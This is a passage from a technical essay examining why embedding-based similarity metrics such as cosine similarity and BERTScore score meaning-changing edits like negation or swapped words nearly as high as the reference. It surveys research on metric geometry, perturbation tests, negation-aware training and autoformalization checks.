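Embeddings contain information about negation. *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (2025) compared BERT's embeddings for pairs of sentences that differed in a single property. For negation, 13 dimensions had an importance score of at least 0.8, and the highest score was 0.9987. When the difference was a word swapped for its opposite, more than 20 dimensions scored at least 0.8.

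The common version of BERT has 768 dimensions, and cosine similarity sums contributions from all of them. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that all 768 numbers are equally large and that negating a sentence only reverses the sign of 13 of them. The cosine between the sentence and its negation is then (755 − 13)/768, or 0.97, close to the 1 that two identical embeddings would score. A program that used only those 13 dimensions could tell the two sentences apart perfectly.

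Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, transformed GloVe embeddings so that single axes had recognisable meanings, then calculated how much each axis contributed to the cosine between two words. The cosine between "ultraviolet" and "light" was 0.485, of which 0.296 came from an axis for the spectrum. "Ultraviolet" and "spacecraft" had a cosine of 0.260, more than half of it from an axis for space. The total doesn't show which axes two words agree on, and agreement on other axes can hide a disagreement on one.

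Combining a text's words into one vector dilutes a single wrong word further. Suppose an encoder, a model that turns texts into embeddings, simply averages the embeddings of $n$ words. Let these all have length 1 and be at right angles to each other, and replace one word by another whose cosine with it is $c$. If the new word is also at right angles to the rest, the cosine between the old average and the new one is

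$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{n-1+c}{n}$$

With 12 words and $c = 0.8$, this is 0.98. The words of a text usually have something in common, and if the vectors at any two different positions have a cosine of 0.5, the result rises to 0.997. Real encoders mix information between words before they average, so they can give an important word more influence than this calculation allows.

Which words get that influence depends on the training. *TSDAE* (2021), a paper on training sentence embeddings without labelled data, looked for the word in each pair of related sentences that most affected their cosine. In a model trained on labelled pairs, this was by far most often a noun, while prepositions and words like "the" had little effect. This emphasis on nouns is sensible for finding texts on the same subject, but Output A and the reference share all their nouns ("subscription", "customers"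 and "month"). The paper warns that encoders trained without labels may struggle with tasks where nouns are not the most important words.

Researchers also test encoders against human similarity ratings, and Cao (2025) points out in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* that the usual scale for these ratings is mainly about topic. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it assigns 0.2 to texts that share only a topic and 0.6 to texts that are roughly equivalent but differ in some important information. Output A fits the description for 0.6 quite well, so an encoder that reproduced these ratings perfectly would still score it as more similar than not.

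Cao tried to recover the information about negation by giving more weight to some dimensions. A dimension gets more weight if it contributes much more to the cosine between a sentence and its paraphrase than to the cosine between the sentence and its negation. In one test, eight recent encoders had to pick the true paraphrase from three candidates that combined negations and opposites. They averaged 59% accuracy with their original embeddings and 75% with weights learned from 1,000 examples, while guessing would give 33%.

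In a separate test, weights learned from simple negations reduced agreement with the human similarity ratings by about one point out of 100. Cao recommends using such weights only for tasks that depend on negation, and the original embeddings for tasks such as sorting texts by topic. This is practical, but someone first has to decide that negation matters for the task. For the manager's request, the weights would have to separate pausing from cancelling, a distinction that doesn't involve negation.

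### BERTScore with one wrong word

BERTScore avoids combining a text into one vector, but it still averages the word similarities. In Output A, 11 of the 12 words also occur in the reference. If they match fully, and "cancel" has a cosine of 0.8 with its closest match, "pause", the score is

$$P_{\text{BERT}} = R_{\text{BERT}} = F_{\text{BERT}} = \frac{11 \cdot 1 + 0.8}{12} = \frac{11.8}{12} = 0.98$$

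The same output scored 0.92 on ROUGE-1. Its BERTScore is higher because BERTScore gives most of a point for the wrong word, while ROUGE-1 gives none. In a 100-word text with one such word, the BERTScore would be 0.998.

Output B also scores higher than before. If its words match those of the reference with an average cosine of 0.8 in both directions, it scores 0.80. To outscore Output A, it would need an average above 0.98, which is almost impossible for a text with such different wording. BERTScore's optional weighting for rare words makes little difference. If only the reference's five rarer words counted, all equally, Output A would still score 4.8/5, or 0.96.

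An output can also omit a decisive word with little effect on its score. "Pause the subscription for all customers who have paid this month" leaves out the reference's "not". All 11 of its words have a full match in the reference, so its precision is 1. For recall, BERTScore matches "not" to the closest word in the output, even if that word already matches another. If the two have a cosine of 0.5, recall is 11.5/12 and $F_{\text{BERT}}$ is again 0.98.

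These calculations treat each word's embedding as fixed, but replacing "pause" with "cancel" also slightly shifts the embeddings of "subscription" and other neighbours. If the other 11 words matched at 0.97 instead of 1, Output A would score 0.96. The matching step ignores position, so word order can affect the score only by changing the embeddings. Zhang and colleagues argue that contextual embeddings capture differences such as "A because B" versus "B because A" well. The shift would have to be large to offset all the unchanged words, and experiments with negated and reversed texts can measure its size.

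### Why scores crowd near the top of the scale

Unrelated texts may have a BERTScore above 0.8, so a score of 0.98 is less impressive than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues say in their release notes for the BERTScore software that RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, gives good and bad examples very similar scores even when it ranks them correctly. They suspect that the geometry of the embeddings causes this.

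A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose every embedding is the sum of a part $\mathbf{m}$ that is the same for all words and an individual part at right angles to it, and that all the individual parts have the same length. If $s$ is the common part's share of the squared length, two words with individual parts $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ have the cosine

$$\cos(\mathbf{m}+\mathbf{a},\ \mathbf{m}+\mathbf{b}) = s + (1-s)\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})$$

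With $s = 0.83$, two words whose individual parts have nothing in common still have a cosine of 0.83, so the cosines for pairs ranging from unrelated to identical fall between 0.83 and 1.

If the embeddings had this simple structure and the baseline (the average score of random sentence pairs) equalled $s$, baseline rescaling would recover $\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})$ exactly. The documentation for *bert-score 0.3.13* gives an example in which rescaling changes a raw score of 0.959 to 0.759, which implies a baseline of about 0.83. With that baseline, Output A's 0.98 becomes 0.90. Even this may be too low, because a cosine of 0.8 would be below the baseline, and words as closely related as "pause" and "cancel" would probably have a higher cosine than that. At a cosine of 0.95, Output A would score 0.996 before rescaling and 0.98 after.

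Rescaling makes the scores easier to read, so an evaluator is less likely to mistake 0.85 for a good one. But it doesn't change the ranking, so any cut-off on the new scale accepts the same outputs as the corresponding cut-off on the old one.

Training an encoder on cosine doesn't necessarily spread its scores out. According to Hugging Face's *e5 small v2*, the model card for a small text encoder, the encoder's cosines lie around 0.7 to 1.0 because the developers trained it with a low "temperature" of 0.01. In this kind of contrastive training, the model has to give a matching text a larger value of $e^{\cos/0.01}$ than texts that don't match. If the cosines are 0.85 and 0.80, the matching text's value is already $e^5$, or about 148, times as large, so the model can do well in training with small differences between cosines. The card advises users to look at the relative order of scores.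 Cao found that encoders in this family gave scores between 0.6 and 1 to text pairs that people had rated between 0 and 0.2, so a cosine of 0.8 means little without knowing which encoder produced it.

### When training leaves the cosine open

Sometimes a model's training does not determine its cosines at all. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved this for some forms of matrix factorization, a method for recommending items such as films. Let $X$ be a table of which customers chose which items. The model learns two matrices, $A$ and $B$, and predicts the table as $XAB^{\top}$. The rows of $XA$ are the customers' embeddings and the rows of $B$ are the items' embeddings, so each prediction is the dot product of a customer and an item. One common way to train the model is to minimise

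$$\lVert X - XAB^{\top}\rVert_F^2 + \lambda\,\lVert AB^{\top}\rVert_F^2$$

The first term measures the errors of the predictions, and the second discourages large values. Both depend on $A$ and $B$ only through the product $AB^{\top}$. Now take any diagonal matrix $D$ without zeros on its diagonal. Multiplying $A$ by $D$ and $B$ by its inverse stretches or shrinks each axis of the embeddings by its own factor, but

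$$(AD)(BD^{-1})^{\top} = A\,D\,D^{-1}B^{\top} = AB^{\top}$$

The predictions and the training result stay the same, so the data give no reason to prefer one $D$ over another. The cosines between items do change. Take two items with the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a customer with the embedding $(p, q)$:

| Change | Item embeddings | Customer embedding | Predictions | Cosine between the items |
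|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | $(p, q)$ | $p+q$ and $p-q$ | 0 |
| stretch the items' first axis threefold | (3, 1) and (3, −1) | $(p/3, q)$ | $p+q$ and $p-q$ | 0.8 |
| stretch the items' second axis threefold | (1, 3) and (1, −3) | $(p, q/3)$ | $p+q$ and $p-q$ | −0.8 |

In the second row, the dot product of the items is 9 − 1 = 8 and each has a squared length of 10, which gives a cosine of 0.8. Stretching the first axis by a factor $t$ gives a cosine of $(t^2-1)/(t^2+1)$, which can take any value between −1 and 1 depending on $t$. The two items can therefore look nearly identical, unrelated or nearly opposite while the model's recommendations stay the same.

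Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 customers choosing among 1,000 items from five groups. Three reasonable choices of $D$ produced very different patterns of similarity between the items. A second training method, which penalises the sizes of the two sets of embeddings separately, gives unique cosines. Steck and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity.

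The proof covers only linear models, though Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep networks. Their first suggested remedy is to train on cosine similarity itself. An encoder trained this way cannot stretch one axis without changing its predictions, because the predictions are cosines.

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, emphasizes this point and blames the mismatch between training and measurement, not the cosine. That seems right, but Bouhsine also claims that keeping the item embeddings at length 1 during training is enough to avoid the problem, and the example above is an exception. Scaled to length 1, the two items are $(\sqrt{0.5}, \sqrt{0.5})$ and $(\sqrt{0.5}, -\sqrt{0.5})$. Stretching one axis and shrinking the other can turn them into $(\sqrt{0.9}, \sqrt{0.1})$ and $(\sqrt{0.9}, -\sqrt{0.1})$. Both still have length 1, but their cosine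 rises from 0 to 0.8. A sufficiently varied set of items would rule out such changes, so the exception is narrow.

Something similar can happen inside a deep network wherever the next step is linear. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) transformed the hidden layer just before the output of two small image classifiers and adjusted the output weights to compensate. The predictions stayed the same, but the cosines between images changed by an average of 0.13 in one network and 0.05 in the other. In both, an image kept only about eight of its ten nearest neighbours. Cain did not test text encoders, but the result is a reason for caution with embeddings from models like BERT, whose original training rewards predicting words correctly and doesn't involve cosines.

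### Uneven embedding spaces

Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) had already found distortions in BERT's cosines. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, they used pairs of sentences that contain the same word, in either the same sense or different senses, as in "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". They counted a pair as having the same meaning if the cosine between the word's two embeddings was above 0.8, the cut-off that worked best on their training examples. For the most frequent tenth of the words, people judged that 54% of the pairs had the same meaning, but only 25% had a cosine above the cut-off.

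Cosine similarity between embeddings underestimates how similar people judge frequent words to be. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is partly because the embeddings of frequent words are scattered over a larger region. A simple correction for frequency hardly improved the match with human ratings. BERTScore could therefore score a good paraphrase made of everyday words too low, though the study tested pairs of words, not whole outputs.

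A larger problem arises when a few directions dominate the embedding space. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 similarity measures on 19 encoders and seven datasets. In GPT-2, the most extreme case, one of the 768 dimensions held 41% of the variance, and random pairs of sentences had an average cosine of 0.996.

Rank-based measures are less sensitive than cosine similarity to unusually large values, because they compare only the order of the numbers in each embedding. For example, the embeddings (10, 1, 2, 3) and (10, 3, 2, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.96, because the two tens contribute 100 of the 110 in their dot product. Their rank correlation is only 0.2, because each ten counts only as the largest number in its embedding and the other three numbers are in reverse order.

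On the nine encoders where a few directions dominated, the rank-based measure's correlation with human labels was on average 0.053 higher than cosine's. To test whether those directions caused the gap, Parupudi removed the ten strongest from the embeddings. Cosine's average correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.42, and the advantage of the best alternative measure shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10%. This is good evidence that the dominant directions caused the gap, although removing them also removes any other information they contain.

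The best alternative beat cosine by only 0.001 on the other ten encoders, which spread their variance more evenly. This group includes most of the encoders trained specifically to compare texts. Embeddings taken straight from a general language model are worth checking for dominant directions first. For purpose-built encoders, cosine is already about as good as any simple formula, so changing the formula is unlikely to move "pause" and "cancel" much further apart.

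## Experiments that change the meaning of a text by a small edit

The calculations for Output A used assumed similarities between words. Researchers can measure the actual effect of a wrong word by editing texts on purpose. They take a text $r$ as the reference, write one version $y^{+}$ that keeps its meaning and another version $y^{-}$ that changes it, and check whether a metric $m$ puts the two in the right order:

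$$m(y^{+}, r) > m(y^{-}, r)$$

If the reference is "pause the subscription", $y^{+}$ could be "suspend the subscription" and $y^{-}$ could be "cancel the subscription". The researchers know which version is wrong because they changed its meaning on purpose.

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a 44-word sentence announcing that funding "may be available" for certain grants. Inserting "not" produces a sentence with a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the original, while two affirmative versions that differ by two words score only 0.96. The negated sentence is a near miss, a text with almost the same wording as the reference but a different meaning. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) also counts as near misses texts that swap who did what to whom or attach an adjective to the wrong noun.

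### Stress tests of 2022

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, added errors to good human-written texts and checked whether the scores fell as the errors increased. The metrics passed most of the tests, but cutting off the end of a summary did not reliably lower BERTScore or ROUGE. For BERTScore, the remaining words matched the references better on average, so precision rose and cancelled out the loss of recall.

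Negation does not appear in their list of failures. But a metric passed if it scored the negated texts even slightly lower than the same texts without the negation. A good paraphrase may also lower the score, and this test can't show whether negation lowers it more.

### Eighteen measures on the same edits

Nikiema, Djiré and colleagues (2025), in *How Small Transformation Expose the Weakness of Semantic Similarity Measures*, compared altered texts with paraphrases, using 18 measures in all. They started from short descriptions of programming tasks on the website Stack Overflow. A tool then replaced words with synonyms or opposites, added or removed a negation, shuffled the words, or translated the text into French. They also paired unrelated descriptions, and had people rate a sample that they put at 1,141 pairs. These are some of the average scores:

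| Measure | Synonyms | French translation | Negation | Opposites | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| BERTScore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Cosine, all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| Cosine, OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
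| DeepSeek-V3 as judge | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.46 |

BERTScore rated both the negated texts and the texts with opposites above the synonym versions. The sentence encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 rated the synonym versions above the texts with opposites, but not above the negated texts. OpenAI's encoder rated the synonym versions above both, though it put them only 0.01 above the negated texts. The two LLM judges separated the altered texts from the synonym versions by wide margins.

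Nikiema and colleagues studied code, where they could check meaning by running the programs. They took 561 solutions to programming problems and made harmless changes, such as renaming variables, and harmful ones, such as replacing a plus with a minus. Test cases confirmed that programs with harmless changes still worked and that those with harmful changes behaved differently. They also paired solutions that solved the same problem correctly but differed in complexity.

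| Measure | Harmless edit | Same task, different complexity | Altered behaviour | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, CodeBERT | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Cosine, OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.00 |

CodeBERT, an encoder for program code, gave altered programs a score of 1.00. The LLM judges did worse on code than on text. GPT-4o scored altered programs about the same as correct programs of a different complexity, and DeepSeek-V3 scored the altered ones higher. The judges' task was to rate similarity, and a program with one wrong operator is very similar to the original. These results don't measure how well a judge does when it sees the request and has to decide whether an output meets it.

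#### Other distance measures

Nikiema and colleagues then kept the embeddings and replaced cosine with other measures. With a similarity based on Euclidean (straight-line) distance, CodeBERT's score for programs that solve different tasks fell from 0.97 to 0.33, and its score for altered programs fell from 1.00 to 0.76. They report these changes as improvements of 66% and 24%, and conclude that the distance measure is the main problem for code. Euclidean distance did make programs for a different task easier to recognise, but it didn't help identify broken versions of the right program, because the score for harmless edits fell by 31%, from 1.00 to 0.69, which is lower than the score for altered programs.

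On text it hardly changed the scores. If two embeddings have length 1, as those of many sentence encoders do, then

$$\lVert\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v}\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v})$$

and the two measures always rank pairs in the same order. The best alternative for text lowered the scores of altered texts by 20–25%. Nikiema and colleagues report this only for altered texts, so it is unclear whether the synonym versions kept a higher score or fell just as far.

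#### How far to trust the figures

The study's main figures are false positive rates of 95–100% for traditional and embedding metrics. These rates are based on expecting texts with the same meaning to score at least 0.8 and texts with different meanings at most 0.3. That is unreasonable for BERTScore, because even unrelated texts averaged 0.82. When the scores are rescaled with 0.82 as the baseline, the synonym versions score 0.56 and the altered texts 0.72, so the texts with a changed meaning still wrongly score higher, whatever cut-off is used.

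The study's category labels are inconsistent and need checking before anyone quotes the tables. The methods section numbers the text categories differently from the results section, and a later table swaps negation and opposites. The figures above use the results section's labels because they fit the scores best. For example, sentence encoders score close to zero on the category labeled unrelated. The 1,141 pairs would make seven categories of 163, but the study reports only six. It also reports an average ROUGE-L of 0.00 for shuffled texts, which is impossible for short texts that contain the same words. These problems don't affect the BERTScore result, but they make the study a poor source for exact error rates.

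A bigger problem is that the edits differed in size. The synonym versions shared much less wording with the originals (BLEU 0.44) than the negated texts did (0.79). BERTScore may have ranked the negated texts higher simply because they contained fewer changes.

### Edits of equal size

Researchers can control for the size of an edit by making the harmless edit as large as the harmful one. *Compared to What?* (2026), a paper on how language models react to changed prompts, did this with 100 medical case descriptions. For each harmful or otherwise relevant change, a model wrote a paraphrase with about the same number of changed words. If the change was one word for the patient's gender, the paraphrase also changed one word.

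Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, applied the same idea to embeddings. For each of 20 original texts, the test set contained faithful and reversed versions, some close to the original in wording and some distant. Frias measured the AUROC, which is the probability that a random faithful version scores higher than a random reversed one. Random guessing would give 0.5. Frias tested nine encoder setups on two tasks, which gave 18 results.

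When reversals in nearly the original wording were compared with paraphrases in new wording, the AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 cases, meaning that every reversal outscored every paraphrase. When overlap in wording was equal, the AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.82 across setups. In the most direct comparison, where both reversals and paraphrases kept most of the original words, the two best encoders reached 0.79 to 0.90. The samples were small, with ten pairs of each kind per task, and only one person labelled them.

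The best encoders therefore detect reversals, but new wording lowers their scores more than a reversal does. This matters for grading outputs because an evaluator can't make a correct answer use the reference's words. Frias found an AUROC of 0 on pairs like Output A, which is the cancellation in familiar words, and Output B, which is the correct instruction in new ones.

In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) largely avoided the problem of shared words by comparing across languages. They took an English sentence and its translation, made an altered English version, and checked whether encoders placed the translation closer to the original than to the altered version. Neither English version shares many words with a Finnish translation, for example, so counting common words helps little. They tested four edits: adding a negation, swapping who did what to whom, using an opposite,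 and using a more general word, such as "bird" for "penguin". Negation was consistently the easiest to detect, and no encoder got everything right. On one of the datasets, accuracy was 16% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences, even though only one sentence had changed, as one would expect if a single vector has to represent the whole text.

Some of their altered sentences were probably too easy to reject, because the program that generated them from a diagram of the sentence's meaning sometimes garbled the rest of the sentence, as in "The effects that the tide looks at". The finding that negation is easiest to detect also doesn't match Nikiema and colleagues' results, where most sentence encoders scored negated texts higher than texts with opposites. How hard an edit is to detect seems to depend on how the researchers make it, so it is too early to rank edits in general.

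Search engines have a similar problem with queries that contain "not". Each item in the NevIR benchmark has two queries that differ by a negation and two documents, one correct for each query. *NSFL* (2026) reports that the encoder BGE-Large ranked the correct document first for both queries in 26% of the pairs, and E5-base did so in 19%. Random guessing would succeed in 25% (*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, 2025).

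BGE-Large and E5-base usually ranked the same document first with and without the negation, so they were not guessing. Counting each query separately, they were right 61% and 58% of the time. An encoder that gets exactly one query of a pair right has ranked the same document first for both. Combining these figures with the share of pairs they got entirely right shows that this happened in 2 × (0.61 − 0.26), or about 71%, of the pairs for BGE-Large (using unrounded figures) and 77% for E5-base.

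*NSFL* improved the results by exaggerating the effect of the negation. With $q_1$ for the affirmative query, $q_2$ for the negated one and $S$ for the encoder's score, it ranked a document $d$ by

$$2\,S(q_2, d) - S(q_1, d)$$

This raised the share of pairs with both answers correct to 51% for BGE-Large and 44% for E5-base. The embeddings therefore contained useful information about the negation that was largely missing from the ordinary score. The method needs the affirmative version of the query, so a person or program must first detect the negation.

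Models that match text with sound have the same weakness. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) found that the models placed a negated query at least as close to its affirmative version as to a paraphrase with the same meaning. When the query excluded a sound, the models still tended to rank recordings with that sound above recordings without it.

### Conclusions from negated evidence

Most of these tests use single sentences altered by programs or researchers. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) came closer to normal use. It had language models write the conclusions of 81 medical meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. The models received the abstracts of those earlier studies, either as published or with every factual claim negated. When given the negated abstracts, the models generally followed them and wrote coherent but false conclusions.

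BERTScore compared each conclusion with the published one. Average scores were between 0.835 and 0.855 for conclusions from the real abstracts and between 0.840 and 0.845 for those from the negated ones. Five of the seven models scored slightly higher with the negated evidence, although the differences were within the margin of error. A panel of three LLM judges, which also saw the published conclusion, gave average scores of 2.6–3.2 out of 5 to conclusions from the real abstracts and 1.0–1.2 to those from the negated ones.

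This is stronger evidence than the single-sentence tests in one respect, because models wrote the whole outputs in their own words. Besides its trouble with negation, BERTScore barely distinguished conclusions based on the real abstracts from conclusions that models wrote without any abstracts, while both human experts and LLM judges separated the two. The experts did not rate conclusions from negated evidence, so the LLM judges' low scores for those can't be checked directly against human ratings. Still, it is hard to see why a conclusion that contradicts the published one should get the same score as one that agrees with it.

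### Paraphrases and unrelated texts

Embedding metrics do much better when the wrong text is about something else. In *Using Semantic Uncertainty to Estimate Transition Relevance in Turn-taking*, Umair and de Ruiter (2026) tested whether an encoder could recognise similar meanings in fragments of speech. They built 78 sets, each with an original, a paraphrase in different words and an unrelated fragment of similar length. One set was "was a really tough experience", "was incredibly challenging and difficult" and "from the main hallway suddenly".

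The original was closer to its paraphrase than to the unrelated fragment in 77 of the 78 sets. The average cosine similarity was 0.861 for paraphrases and 0.654 for unrelated fragments. The researchers checked that the paraphrases used distinct wording, so the encoder could not have relied on shared words alone. They tested one encoder on texts of about 5–10 tokens (words or pieces of words), but Nikiema and colleagues found a similar pattern with all-mpnet-base-v2, which scored synonym versions at 0.83 and unrelated texts at 0.03.

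These metrics, even those based on word overlap, can therefore help find off-topic outputs or group answers that make the same point. He et al. tested UniEval, a metric that uses a language model to rate summaries, on a fake summary that only declared itself coherent, consistent and relevant. UniEval gave the fake 0.905 and real summaries 0.864. ROUGE-L gave the fake 0.126 and real summaries 0.286, because the fake shared few words with the references.

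The hard part is distinguishing a paraphrase from a near miss, which has similar wording but a different meaning. The 78 sets contained no near misses, such as "was not a tough experience", so the 77 correct results don't show how the encoder would handle one.

A test that contains only easy negatives can make a metric look safer than it is. Ouf, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Engineering User Stories from Code using Large Language Models*, wanted a metric for user stories, one-sentence statements of what a user wants from a piece of software and why. They made 60 pairs, 20 in each of three categories, and compared the average scores (out of 100):

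| Metric | Few words changed, same meaning | About half the words changed, same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore with BERT | 97 | 85 | 60 |
| BERTScore with RoBERTa | 99 | 96 | 81 |
| BLEU | 90 | 65 | 56 |
| ROUGE-L | 89 | 55 | 50 |

Every metric ranked the categories correctly on average. But BLEU and ROUGE-L scored the paraphrases only 9 and 5 points higher than the stories with a different meaning, and Ouf and colleagues rejected both. They chose BERTScore with BERT and counted texts scoring at least 0.9 as faithful and those scoring 0.65 or less as different in meaning.

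In their example of a different meaning, encrypted storage for security becomes compression to save space. A subtler error would be a story that describes sorting orders from oldest to newest when the code sorts them from newest to oldest. That story would probably score above 0.9 and count as faithful, because most of its words are unchanged. Ouf and colleagues later found that all their models' average scores stayed well above 0.65, and concluded that the stories kept the intended meaning. The scores support only the weaker conclusion that the stories were mostly about the right subject.

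### Surface noise and missing information

A good metric's score should barely change when a text contains spelling mistakes, but should fall when information is missing. *SAGE* (Goel, Lee and Ramchandran, 2025) tested five embedding models and four traditional measures for both properties on long documents. None of them did well at everything.

The robustness test used versions of a document with surface noise, such as every tenth character deleted, and versions with damaged meaning, such as shuffled words. The version with surface noise should score highest, followed by a summary and then the versions with damaged meaning. The best result was 0.333, from a measure that counts character edits. The best embedding model reached 0.319, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small reached only 0.011.

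Goel and colleagues read the 0.333 as a failure rate of 67%, but the paper defines the score in two ways. In the main text, the score counts the documents for which the entire order is right, while in the appendix it is the average of three comparisons. Under the second definition, a measure that always gets one comparison right and the other two wrong would score one third, and the character-edit measure scored between 0.331 and 0.335 on all three datasets. The required order is also debatable, because a document with its sentences shuffled still contains all its information, which is a good case for ranking it above a short summary.

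The test of sensitivity to information seems to favour traditional measures. Jaccard similarity, which is the number of different words two texts share divided by the number in either, reached 0.905, compared with 0.794 for the best embedding models. Goel and colleagues had inserted meaningless filler or removed part of the text, and then compared each score with an expected value. If the change is $p$ times as long as the original document, that value is

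$$1 - \frac{p}{1+p} = \frac{1}{1+p}$$

This almost guarantees that Jaccard does well on the insertion test. If a document has 100 different words and the filler adds 50 new ones, $p$ is 0.5 and the Jaccard similarity is 100/150, the expected 1/1.5. When Goel and colleagues removed text instead, Jaccard averaged 0.85 over the six datasets and the best embedding model 0.87. Neither version of the test reverses what a document says. A high score means a measure falls steadily as text is added or removed, which is useful for finding incomplete copies but not for telling "cancel" from "pause".

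### Training a metric on negation

One way to fix a metric that misses negation is to train it on negated sentences. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, collected nearly 69,000 sentence pairs, half of them negated and half paraphrased. They used these pairs and human ratings of translations to train NegBLEURT, a version of the learned metric BLEURT, and NegMPNet, a version of the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2.

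They then tested both on DEMETR, a collection of translations with deliberate errors. The numbers below show how strongly each error lowered the score, with an entirely unrelated translation for comparison:

| Error | BLEURT-20 | NegBLEURT | all-mpnet-base-v2 | NegMPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Opposite | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Wrong number | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
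| Wrong name | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Wrong gender | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Missing adjective or adverb | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Unrelated translation | 0.81 | 1.64 | 0.98 | 1.03 |

Training on negation worked very well for negation and partly carried over to opposites. It did little for wrong numbers or missing words, and NegMPNet became less sensitive to wrong names. (The comparison for BLEURT is rough, because NegBLEURT started from a much smaller version than BLEURT-20.)

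Even the gain on opposites may not reflect generalization. The largest source of training data was a set of false claims about Wikipedia articles, and people had written some of these by replacing a word with its opposite. When Anschütz and colleagues left that source out, NegBLEURT's sensitivity to opposites fell from 0.38 to 0.10. But this also removed most of the training examples, so it is hard to tell whether the drop came from losing the examples with opposites or from having less data overall.

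The training also lowered NegMPNet's average score on 20 search tasks from 43.1 to 36.1, though the model got better at sorting texts into categories. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* reports a similar trade-off. An encoder that keeps a sentence far from its negation may do worse at finding texts on the same subject, which is what search usually requires.

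An evaluator who knows one way outputs tend to fail can train a metric to detect it, but training on "not" covers few of the ways the billing instruction could go wrong.

### Errors that models make themselves

He and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic errors do not cover real ones well. Researchers choose edits that a program can make by rule, such as inserting "not" or swapping an operator. When a model misinterprets a request, its output will seldom differ from the reference answer by just one such edit. The model is more likely to write a fluent instruction that omits the schools, or to explain how subscriptions work when the manager wanted a message to send. We can't learn from these experiments how common such failures are, or what share of them a metric would catch.

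Near misses made by editing the reference also keep most of its words, so they almost always score near the top of the scale. Real outputs, right or wrong, often share few words with the reference. Wrong ones then don't score high just because of shared words, so a metric may separate good outputs from bad ones better than it does in these tests. In MedMeta, the models wrote the outputs in their own words and BERTScore still failed to separate good from bad, but the researchers had caused the errors by negating the evidence.

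## Experiments in which a program or proof checker shows what task was done

A functional check tests what an output does, whatever its wording. For example, a program can run generated code, or query a database to see whether a subscription is still active, so nobody has to judge whether two texts mean the same thing. The check also works on models' own outputs, with the mistakes that models really make. If researchers also score those outputs with a similarity metric, they can see how well the score predicts success.

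### Provable statements of the wrong theorem

In autoformalization, a model translates a mathematical statement from ordinary language into a formal language such as Lean, whose software can check proofs. Lean first checks that the translated statement is well formed, which is called type checking. For example, it would reject a statement that a triangle is an even number. If someone supplies a proof, Lean also checks that it proves the statement. Neither check compares the formal statement with the original sentence.

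The order of "for every" and "there is" often decides what a statement claims. For whole numbers, compare

$$\forall x\ \exists y\ (y > x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \exists y\ \forall x\ (y > x)$$

The first formula means that for every number there is a larger one, which is true, while the second means that one number is larger than every number, which is false. Both contain exactly the same symbols, so ROUGE-1 gives them a score of 1. The difference is easy to miss in ordinary language, where "There is a phone number for every customer" can mean one number each or one number for all of them.

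Nobody can prove the second formula, so a failed proof attempt would at least raise suspicion. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, give an example in which the wrong version is provable. The original theorem is that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (The numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends, are a compact set.) A faithful translation concludes that the set $K$ contains a point $x$ where the function $f$ is at least as large as at every other point:

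$$\exists x \in K\ \ \forall y \in K\ \ f(y) \le f(x)$$

With the first two parts swapped, the conclusion is that for every point $y$ there is some point $x$ with $f(x) \ge f(y)$. That holds for any function, because $x$ can be $y$ itself. The model has replaced a basic theorem of analysis with a trivial statement, and Lean will accept a proof of that statement.

The BLEU-4 scores below compare only the conclusions, with each symbol as a word and brackets ignored:

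| Version | Same theorem | Provable | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | yes | yes | 1 |
| Faithful, with $x$ and $y$ renamed $a$ and $b$ | yes | yes | 0 |
| Swapped order | no | yes | 0.82 |
| Without the condition that $K$ is not empty | no | no | 1 |

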